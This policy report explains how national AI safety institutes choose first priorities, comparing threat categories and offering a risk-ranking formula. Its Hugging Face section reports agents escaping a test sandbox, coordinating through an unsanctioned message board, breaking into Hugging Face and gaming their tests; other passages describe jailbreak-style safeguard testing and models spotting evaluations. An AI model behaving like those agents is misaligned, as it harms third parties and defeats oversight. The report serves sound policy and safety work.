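# How national AI safety institutes choose their first priorities

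## What national AI safety institutes are and why their first choices last

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the state on them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies, some of which are called security institutes, centres or offices. The institutes work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. No institute has enough staff to study every risk these models might pose, so each has had to choose which to study first.

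In the usual arrangement, a developer lets the institute's staff use a model before its public release, known as pre-deployment access. The staff try to find out how much the model would help someone planning a cyberattack or building a weapon, how it behaves when left to work alone, and how easily a determined user can bypass its protections. They report their findings to the developer and the government. In most countries, the developer then decides what to do with the model.

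### Advice without powers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and stated that it was not a regulator. The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions about release. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers. Without these powers, an institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, fix a fault in it or keep it off the market. The EU AI Office is the main exception, because it evaluates models much as an institute does but also regulates under the EU's AI Act.

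Araujo and colleagues thought the early institutes benefited from their lack of powers, which kept them small and technical, spared them political fights over regulation, and made them easier for companies to work with. They also suspected that companies cooperated partly because the requests were backed by a government that could turn to stronger measures. But they conceded that one agency with both the expertise and the powers might write better rules.

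The autumn of 2026 showed that an institute can lose access to new models under this arrangement. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the British institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* then relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until American officials had tested them. The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. A day later Kanishka Narayan,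 the British minister for AI, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

British officials had spent weeks negotiating, according to Narayan in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, but their agreements with the developers were voluntary and could not be enforced. Narayan conceded, as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

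It is unclear whether Britain will stay with voluntary agreements. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the government still thought they were enough or was considering statutory requirements. Narayan (2026) told another committee later that month that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

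### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. The institutes had unequal resources from the start. Araujo and colleagues put British funding at about £100 million up to 2030, with dozens of researchers, and the American budget at $10 million for 2024/25, with around a dozen staff.

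At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to support the growth of such institutes and connect them. The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement set no specific goals or mechanism for the collaboration and only listed things it "may include", such as shared research and jointly built tests. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members of the network that followed. Kenya, which had not signed, did join as a founding member. The members set their first meeting for 21 and 22 November 2024 in San Francisco.

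The network still has those ten members but is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) records that the network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as did the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments are still founding institutes. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set one up, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

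### What the first institutes did

Araujo and colleagues sorted the work of the first wave of institutes into research, standards, and cooperation. Research meant mostly empirical work on making advanced models safer and assessing their safety. The British institute, for example, published Inspect, a software framework for testing models, and explored safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards meant guidelines and protocols intended to change what companies do, such as the American institute's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation covered the summits, the agreements between institutes, and an international scientific report on AI risks that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and the British institute supported.

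Evaluation, the testing of models, is part of all three functions. Researchers build the tests, standards bodies can turn a test that works into a common protocol, and governments that use the same tests can compare their findings. This is why Araujo and colleagues treated evaluation as the core activity rather than a fourth function. Others divide the work differently, though the labels matter little. The British founding paper listed evaluation as a separate function, beside foundational research and the exchange of information. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute in 2024, spoke to CSIS of research, testing and guidance.

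The date of the study matters more, because the three institutes it covers were very young. In October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on specific evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would use tests from abroad. The study shouldn't be read as a description of what institutes do in 2026 or as a template for a new one.

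### Three kinds of evaluation

The British founding paper distinguished between what a system can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Each has since become a separate kind of test.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For example, they might place a model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence, and hide a file on the best-protected machine. They then give the model good tools and clear instructions to fetch the file, and record how many of the steps needed it completes.

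A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being asked. For example, testers might have the model repair a faulty program on a computer where an administrator's password is in plain view but is not needed for the repair. They run the task a few hundred times and count how often the model uses the password anyway.

A safeguard evaluation tests the developer's protections against harmful use. Testers take the product as a customer would receive it and ask, for example, for help making a nerve agent. When it refuses, they reword the request, put it in a story or switch languages, and they record how much effort it takes to get past the protections, if they succeed.

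A good result in one is weak evidence about the others. A model may have formidable hacking skills and almost never use them without being asked, or refuse every dangerous request from a customer and still take the password without permission. A poor score doesn't prove that a capability is missing, because the testers may not have known how to bring it out. The British founders identified this gap between measured and actual capability as a research problem in 2023, and the network's 2026 guidance still includes a part on it. According to Araujo and colleagues, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, object more broadly that companies can game such tests and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the many places where people will use it.

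### Safety and security

In this field, safety usually means protection against unintended failure, such as a system doing something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Security means protection against people who attack or misuse the system. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the 2023 summit, includes both kinds of risk in the phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The British founders included both safety and security in their institute's scope.

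Safety and security are hard to separate because the same capability matters to both. According to Onwurah's letter, in July 2026 several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an ordinary security breach for Hugging Face, but it was a safety failure for OpenAI because its own system had done what the test limits were meant to prevent. An institute that studied only criminals with AI tools would have measured the relevant hacking skill but might have missed how the agents came to use it.

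The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Better refusals may stop a criminal who asks a model for help with a break-in, but they don't address a model that breaks in without being asked.

### Why first choices last

An institute's early priorities quickly shape whom it hires. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate one another so that humans can judge their answers. Such hires give an institute its standing with other researchers and determine what it is good at. A specialist in pathogens cannot take over the testing of network attacks when a minister changes the priorities.

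Buildings and equipment are even slower to change. The British founders argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Staff who do that work need clearances and secure rooms equipped for the risk they study. A cyber range can't be used to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is correct. The choice of risk also determines the institute's partners, which may be a cybersecurity agency for one risk and weapons laboratories or health authorities for another. These partners help design the tests and come to rely on the results.

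Developers also form expectations. Once a company has agreed to one kind of test, it has settled what its lawyers and security staff will permit. An institute that later wants something different, such as a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, has to negotiate again and cannot compel the company to agree. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that Mint quoted, Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, credited its "trusted relationships" for the access it still had in September 2026.

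The British institute is the clearest case of first choices lasting. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers announced that the taskforce, after four months of building a team, would become the institute, with the same chair, Ian Hogarth, and the same advisory board. They promised it priority access to a new supercomputer, named the United States and Singapore as its first partners, and made its first task setting up the means to test new models before launch. Three years on, testing before launch is still central to its work, and in the autumn of 2026 ministers worked to keep the access it needs for that testing. This is only one institute, however, and a continuing need for such tests would explain some of the continuity regardless of early choices. The British and American institutes have also shifted their emphasis since they opened, so first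 choices are hard to reverse but not binding.

### Which risks, which functions, which models

Two institutes that both decide to start with cyber could have almost no tasks in common, because that decision settles only which risk they will work on. Each still has to choose its functions, such as building new tests, adapting British ones or writing guidance for hospitals and power companies. Each also has to choose which models to examine, such as unreleased ones from American companies, open models that anyone can download, or products that its own country's ministries already use.

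Founders themselves mix the choice of functions with the choice of risks. The British paper of 2023 listed four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities (those that could help someone do serious harm), societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control. Three of these are kinds of risk, but "system safety and security" is mostly about testing safeguards, which a tester can do for any of the other three. Words like "broad" and "narrow" cause similar confusion. Pralle and colleagues describe German proposals for an institute with a narrow technical and scientific mandate that would still cover risks from cybersecurity to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The proposals are consistent because "narrow" describes the institute's functions, not the risks it would cover.

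Of its first choices, an institute has the least control over which models it studies, as the British found in September 2026. This need not stop a new institute from starting. The Seoul statement referred to research, testing and guidance for "commercially and publicly available AI systems", and an institute can study an open model without the developer's permission. Singapore's institute has moved further from frontier models and written about how to test whole systems, including the software and the setting around a model.

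The danger in choosing functions is duplication. Araujo and colleagues observed in 2024 that each institute was mainly running general evaluations with nothing specific to its own country, and they expected diminishing returns as more governments joined. They suggested that countries specialise. Japan and the Netherlands could study the governance of computing power because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain, while Britain and Canada pushed the research forward. An institute that starts late has to consider its marginal contribution, meaning the useful work it would add beyond what others will do anyway. That contribution may come from an unusual function or an unusual set of models as easily as from a neglected risk.

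The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish, before choosing a test, which decision the work will inform, who will make that decision, and what result would change the next step.

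## The threats an institute can choose from

Most official lists of AI threats include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, other crime, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and social harms such as discrimination and job losses. The useful differences for an institute choosing among them are who or what causes the damage, how many of the steps leading to the damage a test can cover, and whether another public body already deals with the problem.

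A dangerous capability does no harm by itself. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sorts the sources of risk into a model's capabilities, its propensities and its circumstances. Circumstances include the tools the model can use, how many users it has and how closely people supervise it. Capability evaluations don't measure propensities or circumstances, so an institute has to study those by other means.

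### Cyberattacks

Criminals and groups linked to states carry out most serious cyberattacks, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that both already use general-purpose AI in them. An attacker has to find a weakness in a system, write code that exploits it, get in, and move through the network to something worth stealing or disabling. A model might help with one or all of these steps. The damage depends on the victim. A hospital with current software and good backups may be disrupted for an afternoon, while one without them may have to turn patients away. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

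Testers can observe a good part of this path because computer networks are easy to simulate. *Our Research Agenda*, which the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, describes more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious software. Specialists also work with each model by hand to find the upper limit of its abilities and the least human help it needs. AISI planned to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than without it, by comparing how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with a model and with only the internet.

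These tests can't predict who will attack whom, or whether a real company's staff would notice an attack. An institute needs the national cybersecurity agency for that, since the agency is usually already responsible for it. Britain's agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, helps AISI identify which attack scenarios could do significant harm.

### What a "cyber" mandate covers

People use the phrase "AI cyber threat" for four different things.

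- **AI-assisted attacks.** A person runs the attack and uses a model for parts of it, such as writing a deceptive email or correcting a piece of code. This lets more people attack and lets skilled attackers work faster. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.
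- **AI-run attacks.** A person chooses the purpose or the target, and AI agents carry out most of the steps. The attacker no longer needs a skilled team and could run many attacks at once.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** Here the AI is the target. An attacker might corrupt the data that a developer trains a model on, hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read, or steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The attacker may not use any AI to do so.
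- **Uninstructed intrusions.** An agent breaks into a system while pursuing a task, although nobody told it to attack that system.

A cyber mandate normally covers attacks that AI assists or carries out. AISI defines cyber misuse as AI systems "being used to support or conduct" malicious activity. Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Both definitions mainly concern people who intend harm. AISI gives attacks on AI systems to its safeguards team, and intrusions that an AI system makes without being told to do so to its autonomous systems team. Samwald and colleagues list model theft among the sources of risk rather than under cyber offence, and uninstructed intrusions fit their definition of loss of control better than their definition of cyber offence.

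A government that wants its institute to start with cyber should therefore specify which of the four it means. A mandate copied from the British cyber team would leave out attacks on AI systems, which may matter a good deal to a country that has no frontier developer but whose ministries rely on AI products.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The usual worry about these weapons, known together as CBRN, is that a model will help a person or group that already wants one, though the EU code also covers accidents. The model might give information about a pathogen or explain why a laboratory procedure failed. The person still has to obtain materials, make the substance, produce enough of it and release it, and can fail at any of these steps for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much these material barriers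 still hinder people. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

Because an institute can't let volunteers try to make a weapon, it has to test indirectly whether a model would help them. It can have specialists judge the model's answers, or give people harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help. It then has to judge how much a good result in the harmless work reveals about making a weapon.

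Safeguards are easier to study directly. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective and selective way to make them safer, but that further training could undo it. On the same day it published a test of whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will provide less protection than the tools' makers hope.

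Defence laboratories, health authorities and the regulators of dangerous materials are usually responsible for CBRN risks. According to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a summary of the government's announcement by the trade association ADS, the British institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. A new institute will depend on such partners more for CBRN than for cyber, because less of the work is public. In its agenda, AISI declined to describe only one of its six risk domains, dual-use science, which includes CBRN work.

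### Fraud, abuse imagery and other crime

A fraudster needs far fewer steps to turn an AI capability into damage. He copies a voice from a recording, calls an employee or relative of the speaker, and asks for money. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who approved transfers of millions and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study they describe, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's 80% of the time.

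Abuse imagery involves even fewer steps, because making and sharing the image is the harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Labeling such an image as fake does little for the person in it, and sexual images of children are harmful whether or not anyone believes they are real.

To test models for criminal misuse, AISI worked with other parts of the British government to write requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors, and produced many rewordings of each. A second model graded every response as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests used only text and single requests, and that they measured whether a model complied, which it could do by giving advice that any criminal already knows.

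Many of the tools for making fake content are free or cheap and need no expertise, so a refusal from the newest model may not stop anyone. This is a problem for an institute that tests only frontier models. It is hard to tell whether the threat is growing, because embarrassed victims and companies often don't report it. Police forces, interior ministries and financial regulators hold most of the responsibility and have the best evidence of what criminals do, which is why AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

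### Loss of control

In loss of control, the AI system itself acts against its operators' intentions, whereas in the earlier categories a person uses a model to do harm. For this to do serious damage, the system must be able to work for a long time without help, tend to pursue something its operators don't want, and have access to tools or networks it can act through. The operators must also fail to notice or fail to stop it.

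AISI's autonomous systems team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as starting from a disaster and working back to the failures that would have to come first. The team then builds tests for the skills involved. One set of 50 tasks covers the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, the model has to complete a legitimate job while secretly sending a model's weights elsewhere, and a second model watches for signs of the theft.

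Tests of propensity are harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. A model might also misbehave so rarely that a few hundred runs would miss it, but the misbehaviour could still matter once millions of people use the model.

Institutes also have to decide what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues limit the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Samwald and colleagues include any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". AISI's domain is broader still and includes systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. An institute that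 adopts the strictest definition will mostly study warning signs of something that has not happened, while one that adopts AISI's can begin by studying incidents.

Cybersecurity agencies and police forces existed long before these models, but no older agency was responsible for keeping AI systems under control. If an institute leaves out the risk of losing control of them, there may be nobody else in its government working on it.

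### Large-scale manipulation

A political campaign, a foreign government or a fraudster can use a model to change what people believe without their full awareness. A company can do something similar by accident if it designs a companion app to keep people talking and the app reinforces a user's delusions. To cause large-scale damage, the model's output has to reach many people, change their minds and change what they do. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people may limit the effect.

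Researchers can measure persuasion in the laboratory by asking people their view before and after they talk to a model. In such studies, models often persuade at least as well as people without special training. AISI has also built a game in which a player questions another, who may be a human or a chatbot, and tries to work out whether the answers are honest. Neither method can show whether a campaign would change an election's result. Researchers also disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends, so an institute can measure how far opinions move without knowing how much of that movement to count as harm.

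Electoral authorities, media regulators and consumer regulators usually share responsibility for this threat, along with the security services where a foreign state is involved. An institute that starts with this threat will have several partners, none of them responsible for all of it.

### Discrimination, privacy and work

Wider social harms often have no attacker. For example, an employer might sort job applications with a model that favours some names over others, a chatbot might repeat personal details from its training data, or firms might find they need fewer junior writers. The damage builds up through many ordinary decisions, most made by people who have never dealt with the developer.

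An evaluator can still test for some of this, by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the results, or by trying to draw personal data out of a model. But no test of a model can show what will happen to jobs, because that depends on what employers do with the model. Bengio and colleagues had to rely on early economic evidence, which showed no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. AISI's societal resilience team, which began in 2025, planned to track the use of AI through adoption data, interviews, case studies and field observation. An institute that wanted to do the same would need to hire social scientists and economists.

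Equality bodies, data protection authorities and labour ministries are usually responsible for these harms, and some have legal powers that most institutes lack. That is a reason to leave the harms to them. But a regulator that can investigate a biased hiring tool may have no staff who can test the model inside it, and an institute could do that testing.

### How three official lists compare

AISI's agenda sets out what one government team would research. The EU code sets out which risks the developers of the most capable models must assess if they sign it. The international report gathers evidence for governments. The table compares their main headings.

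| Threat | AISI, research agenda, 2025 | Samwald and colleagues, EU code, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, international report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber misuse | Cyber offence; always assessed | Cyberattacks |
| CBRN | Dual-use science | All four kinds of weapon, and accidents; always assessed | Biological and chemical risks |
| Other crime | Criminal misuse | Abuse imagery and illegal content, as examples to consider | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
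| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Loss of control; always assessed | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | Human influence | Harmful manipulation; always assessed | Influence and manipulation |
| Unreliable output | Within societal resilience | A source of risk, with no heading of its own | Reliability challenges |
| Work and dependence on AI | Within societal resilience | Economic security and public mental health, as examples to consider | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |
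| Discrimination and privacy | No heading of their own | Examples to consider | Outside the scope |

All three lists have headings for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and manipulation. The lists share people and institutions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio, the chair of the international report, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, and AISI provided part of the report's secretariat.

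The treatment of discrimination and privacy differs most. Under the EU code, a company must always assess the four risks marked in the table. The company must then look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which are systemic for its model. Discrimination and privacy are among the examples it must draw on for that list, but it may conclude that neither is systemic.

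Bengio and colleagues covered both in 2025, along with copyright and environmental effects, but left them out of the 2026 edition, which they narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the rest. They also warned that a risk's inclusion does not make it likely or severe; by the same reasoning, a risk they left out could still be large.

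AISI used different criteria again. It looked for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government research body is best placed to solve. A country that copies the British list also adopts these criteria, which favour risks from the newest models over harms that older and cheaper tools already cause.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

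When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, it did not yet know that the agents responsible were OpenAI's. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the break-in as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. This was reasonable, since the evidence was consistent with a criminal using AI agents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. Nobody had instructed the agents to break in, but Hugging Face could not have known that from its own records.

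OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced and in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on difficult tasks found ways to leave one another messages and to get online. They looked for solutions, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in. Some copied private test data. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

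A cyber team would reconstruct the intrusion, establishing which weaknesses the agents used, what they reached, whether other companies were affected and how quickly anyone noticed. Hugging Face had contained the break-in and announced it three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm that led to the agents. The team would also compare the agents' performance on real networks with their results in simulated ones. It would recommend isolating systems that run untrusted code, limiting what each credential can access and monitoring the accounts that machines use. Any security department would know this advice, and most of it would apply equally if a criminal had sent the agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew much the same lessons and found that only the operator's speed and autonomy were new.

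A loss-of-control team would want to know why the agents left their task and why nobody stopped them. OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding the solution. The team would also examine the human failures. An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such warning signs. AISI's 2025 agenda had proposed tests for a very similar danger, in which agents that are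 supposed to work separately find a way to communicate and coordinate an attack.

OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, though not Hugging Face, and had reduced the refusals that might have held them back. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. A smaller episode in OpenAI's account may be stronger evidence. An agent assigned to re-create a piece of software, with no instruction to hack anything, found a flaw in the test system, used it to reach the original, and submitted a copy as its own work.

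The Hugging Face intrusion fits AISI's description of loss of control, which is harmful action without meaningful human oversight. But it does not meet the stricter standard of Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests and lock the main model away.

OpenAI divided the outside inquiry along much the same lines as the two teams. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check what the agents had done on the networks, while METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to May and concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models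 act as their developers intend, as of security. METR and Redwood's assignment therefore left out the weeks of training in which the behaviour first appeared.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry, in which investigators would search the training data for similar incidents and run experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. A cyber team could do much of its work from network records and the affected machines, but a loss-of-control team would need access to the developer's training process, which is a much larger request for an institute that relies on voluntary access.

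## Ranking the threats against one another

An institute that can afford only one or two of these teams has to compare threats that differ enormously in likelihood and scale. Risk managers usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion. But however large a threat is, an institute also needs to know whether its testers could do anything useful about it and whether another agency is already doing that work.

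A fuller procedure accounts for those possibilities. The institute lists the threats it might study, estimates five quantities for each, and combines them into a score. It then varies the estimates to see whether the ranking changes, and checks the result against its mandate and the models it can access. Each entry should be specific enough for one set of estimates to fit it, so AI-assisted crime and attacks on AI systems, for example, need separate entries.

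### Five estimates and a score

The five quantities are:

- *p*, the probability that the harm happens during the planning period, such as the next three years;
- *H*, the amount of harm if it happens, in any unit that the institute uses for every threat;
- *r*, the share of that harm that good evidence could avert;
- *m*, the institute's marginal contribution, as the share of this benefit that nobody else would provide;
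- *n*, the number of staff-years the work would take.

The value of one staff-year is then:

*p* × *H* × *r* × *m* / *n*

Multiplying *p* by *H* gives the expected harm. Multiplying by *r* leaves the part that good evidence could prevent, and multiplying by *m* leaves the part that would not be prevented without this institute. Dividing by *n* gives the benefit per staff-year.

An institute can easily set *r* too high, because evidence prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, such as a developer who delays a release, a hospital that repairs its software, or a minister who changes a rule. An institute that can only advise should therefore set *r* lower than a regulator would with the same evidence.

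Estimating *m* requires finding out what other organisations are doing. Araujo and colleagues reported criticism that the early institutes might duplicate existing organisations, such as standards bodies, and thought that sector-specific agencies would handle many effects of AI better. Developers also test their own models, but the UK government argued in 2023 that their safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. A company's own test therefore lowers *m*, but not to zero. Secret knowledge of weapons gives a government institute an advantage over companies and universities, but not over a defence laboratory in the same government.

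The British institute's published criteria consider some of the same factors without using numbers. In an early account of its evaluations, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, limited its first tests to risks that were "both significant and plausible", which amounts to a high *H* and a *p* above some minimum. It also required in-house skill or a partner who had it, which keeps *n* low. AISI's later criteria add something close to *m*, because they favour work that suits a government research body. But these criteria only determine which threats qualify. Cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control all qualified in Britain, and an institute with a much smaller budget would still have to choose among them.

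### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. They show how the formula works and are not estimates of the real threats.

| Threat | *p* | *H* | *r* | *m* | *n* | Value per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.015 |
| CBRN | 0.02 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Loss of control | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Cyber, with a higher *m* | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.03 |

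Of the threats in the first three rows, cyber ranks last even though it is 25 times as likely as a CBRN disaster and 50 times as likely as a loss of control. Its expected harm is 5 units, compared with 10 for each of the others. Sella Nevo made a similar distinction in *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, calling cyberattacks the most imminent risk "even if it's not the worst-case scenario". Nevo was comparing *p* with *H*, and neither alone determines where an institute should start.

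The fourth row doubles the institute's marginal contribution to cyber, which moves cyber into first place even though the threat is the same. That contribution depends on what the rest of the government does. If a country has a strong cyber agency that already tests models and warns companies, a second team would mostly repeat its work, and *m* might be 0.3 or less. If the agency is weak, there may be no one else running the tests. Two governments that agree completely about what AI can do could therefore have good reasons to start with different threats.

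But a weak agency may also lower *r*. If nobody can pass a warning to hospitals and power companies or help them repair their systems, the same evidence will prevent less harm. The fourth row halves *r* for cyber to 0.05, which brings its score back to 0.015. A strong agency leaves less for the institute to add but can do more with what the institute finds. It may also lend specialists, which lowers *n*. The institute should therefore ask its cyber agency what it would do about the threat on its own and what it could do with the institute's results.

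### Varying the estimates

The simplest test is to change one estimate at a time and find where the order changes. In the example, cyber's score equals the other two when *m* reaches 0.4. Lowering the probability of loss of control from 1% to 0.75%, a difference no expert could detect, reduces its score to cyber's original score.

The formula is still useful because it shows the institute which estimates are worth improving. A few meetings with the cyber agency could reveal whether *m* is nearer 0.3 or 0.6, but meetings will not establish whether the probability of losing control is 1% or 0.75%. If the choice depends on an estimate like that probability, the institute should admit that it cannot rank the two threats. It should then choose on other grounds, such as which team it could recruit sooner.

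Multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. Suppose *n* is accurate but each of the other four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two. If all four err in the same direction, the score is wrong by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, but the score is still typically wrong by a factor of about four. The gap between 0.015 and 0.02 is much smaller than that, so the first three rows of the example are effectively tied.

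The estimates are worst for rare catastrophes, which have few or no precedents. Their probability also depends heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and their experts gave each of 24 AI risks a more than 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030, with the highest at 21.5%. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date. Some of the gap may be due to who answered, because specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. An institute should take *p* and *H* from the same study. If it combined the 21.5% with the harm of 800 million deaths, its score would be far too high.

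Using a single *p* and *H* for each threat can also bias the comparison. The example counts fairly ordinary cyberattacks but only catastrophes for the other two threats. If cyber also had a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm would rise from 5 to 15 and its score from 0.015 to 0.045, well above the others. Adding smaller incidents to CBRN and loss of control would raise their scores too. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An institute can do the same, multiply each level's probability by its harm, and use the sum in place of *p* × *H*.

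### Minimum coverage and a reserve

An institute can avert more harm by dividing its staff among threats than by putting everyone on the threat with the highest score. The first few specialists usually find the most obvious gaps, and later ones add less, but the formula gives only an average value for a block of work. Suppose that the second ten staff-years on any threat achieve half as much as the first ten, and the third ten half as much as the second. In the original example, an institute that spent 30 staff-years on CBRN would avert 0.35 units of harm. If it spent ten on each threat, it would avert 0.55, even though cyber has the lowest score.

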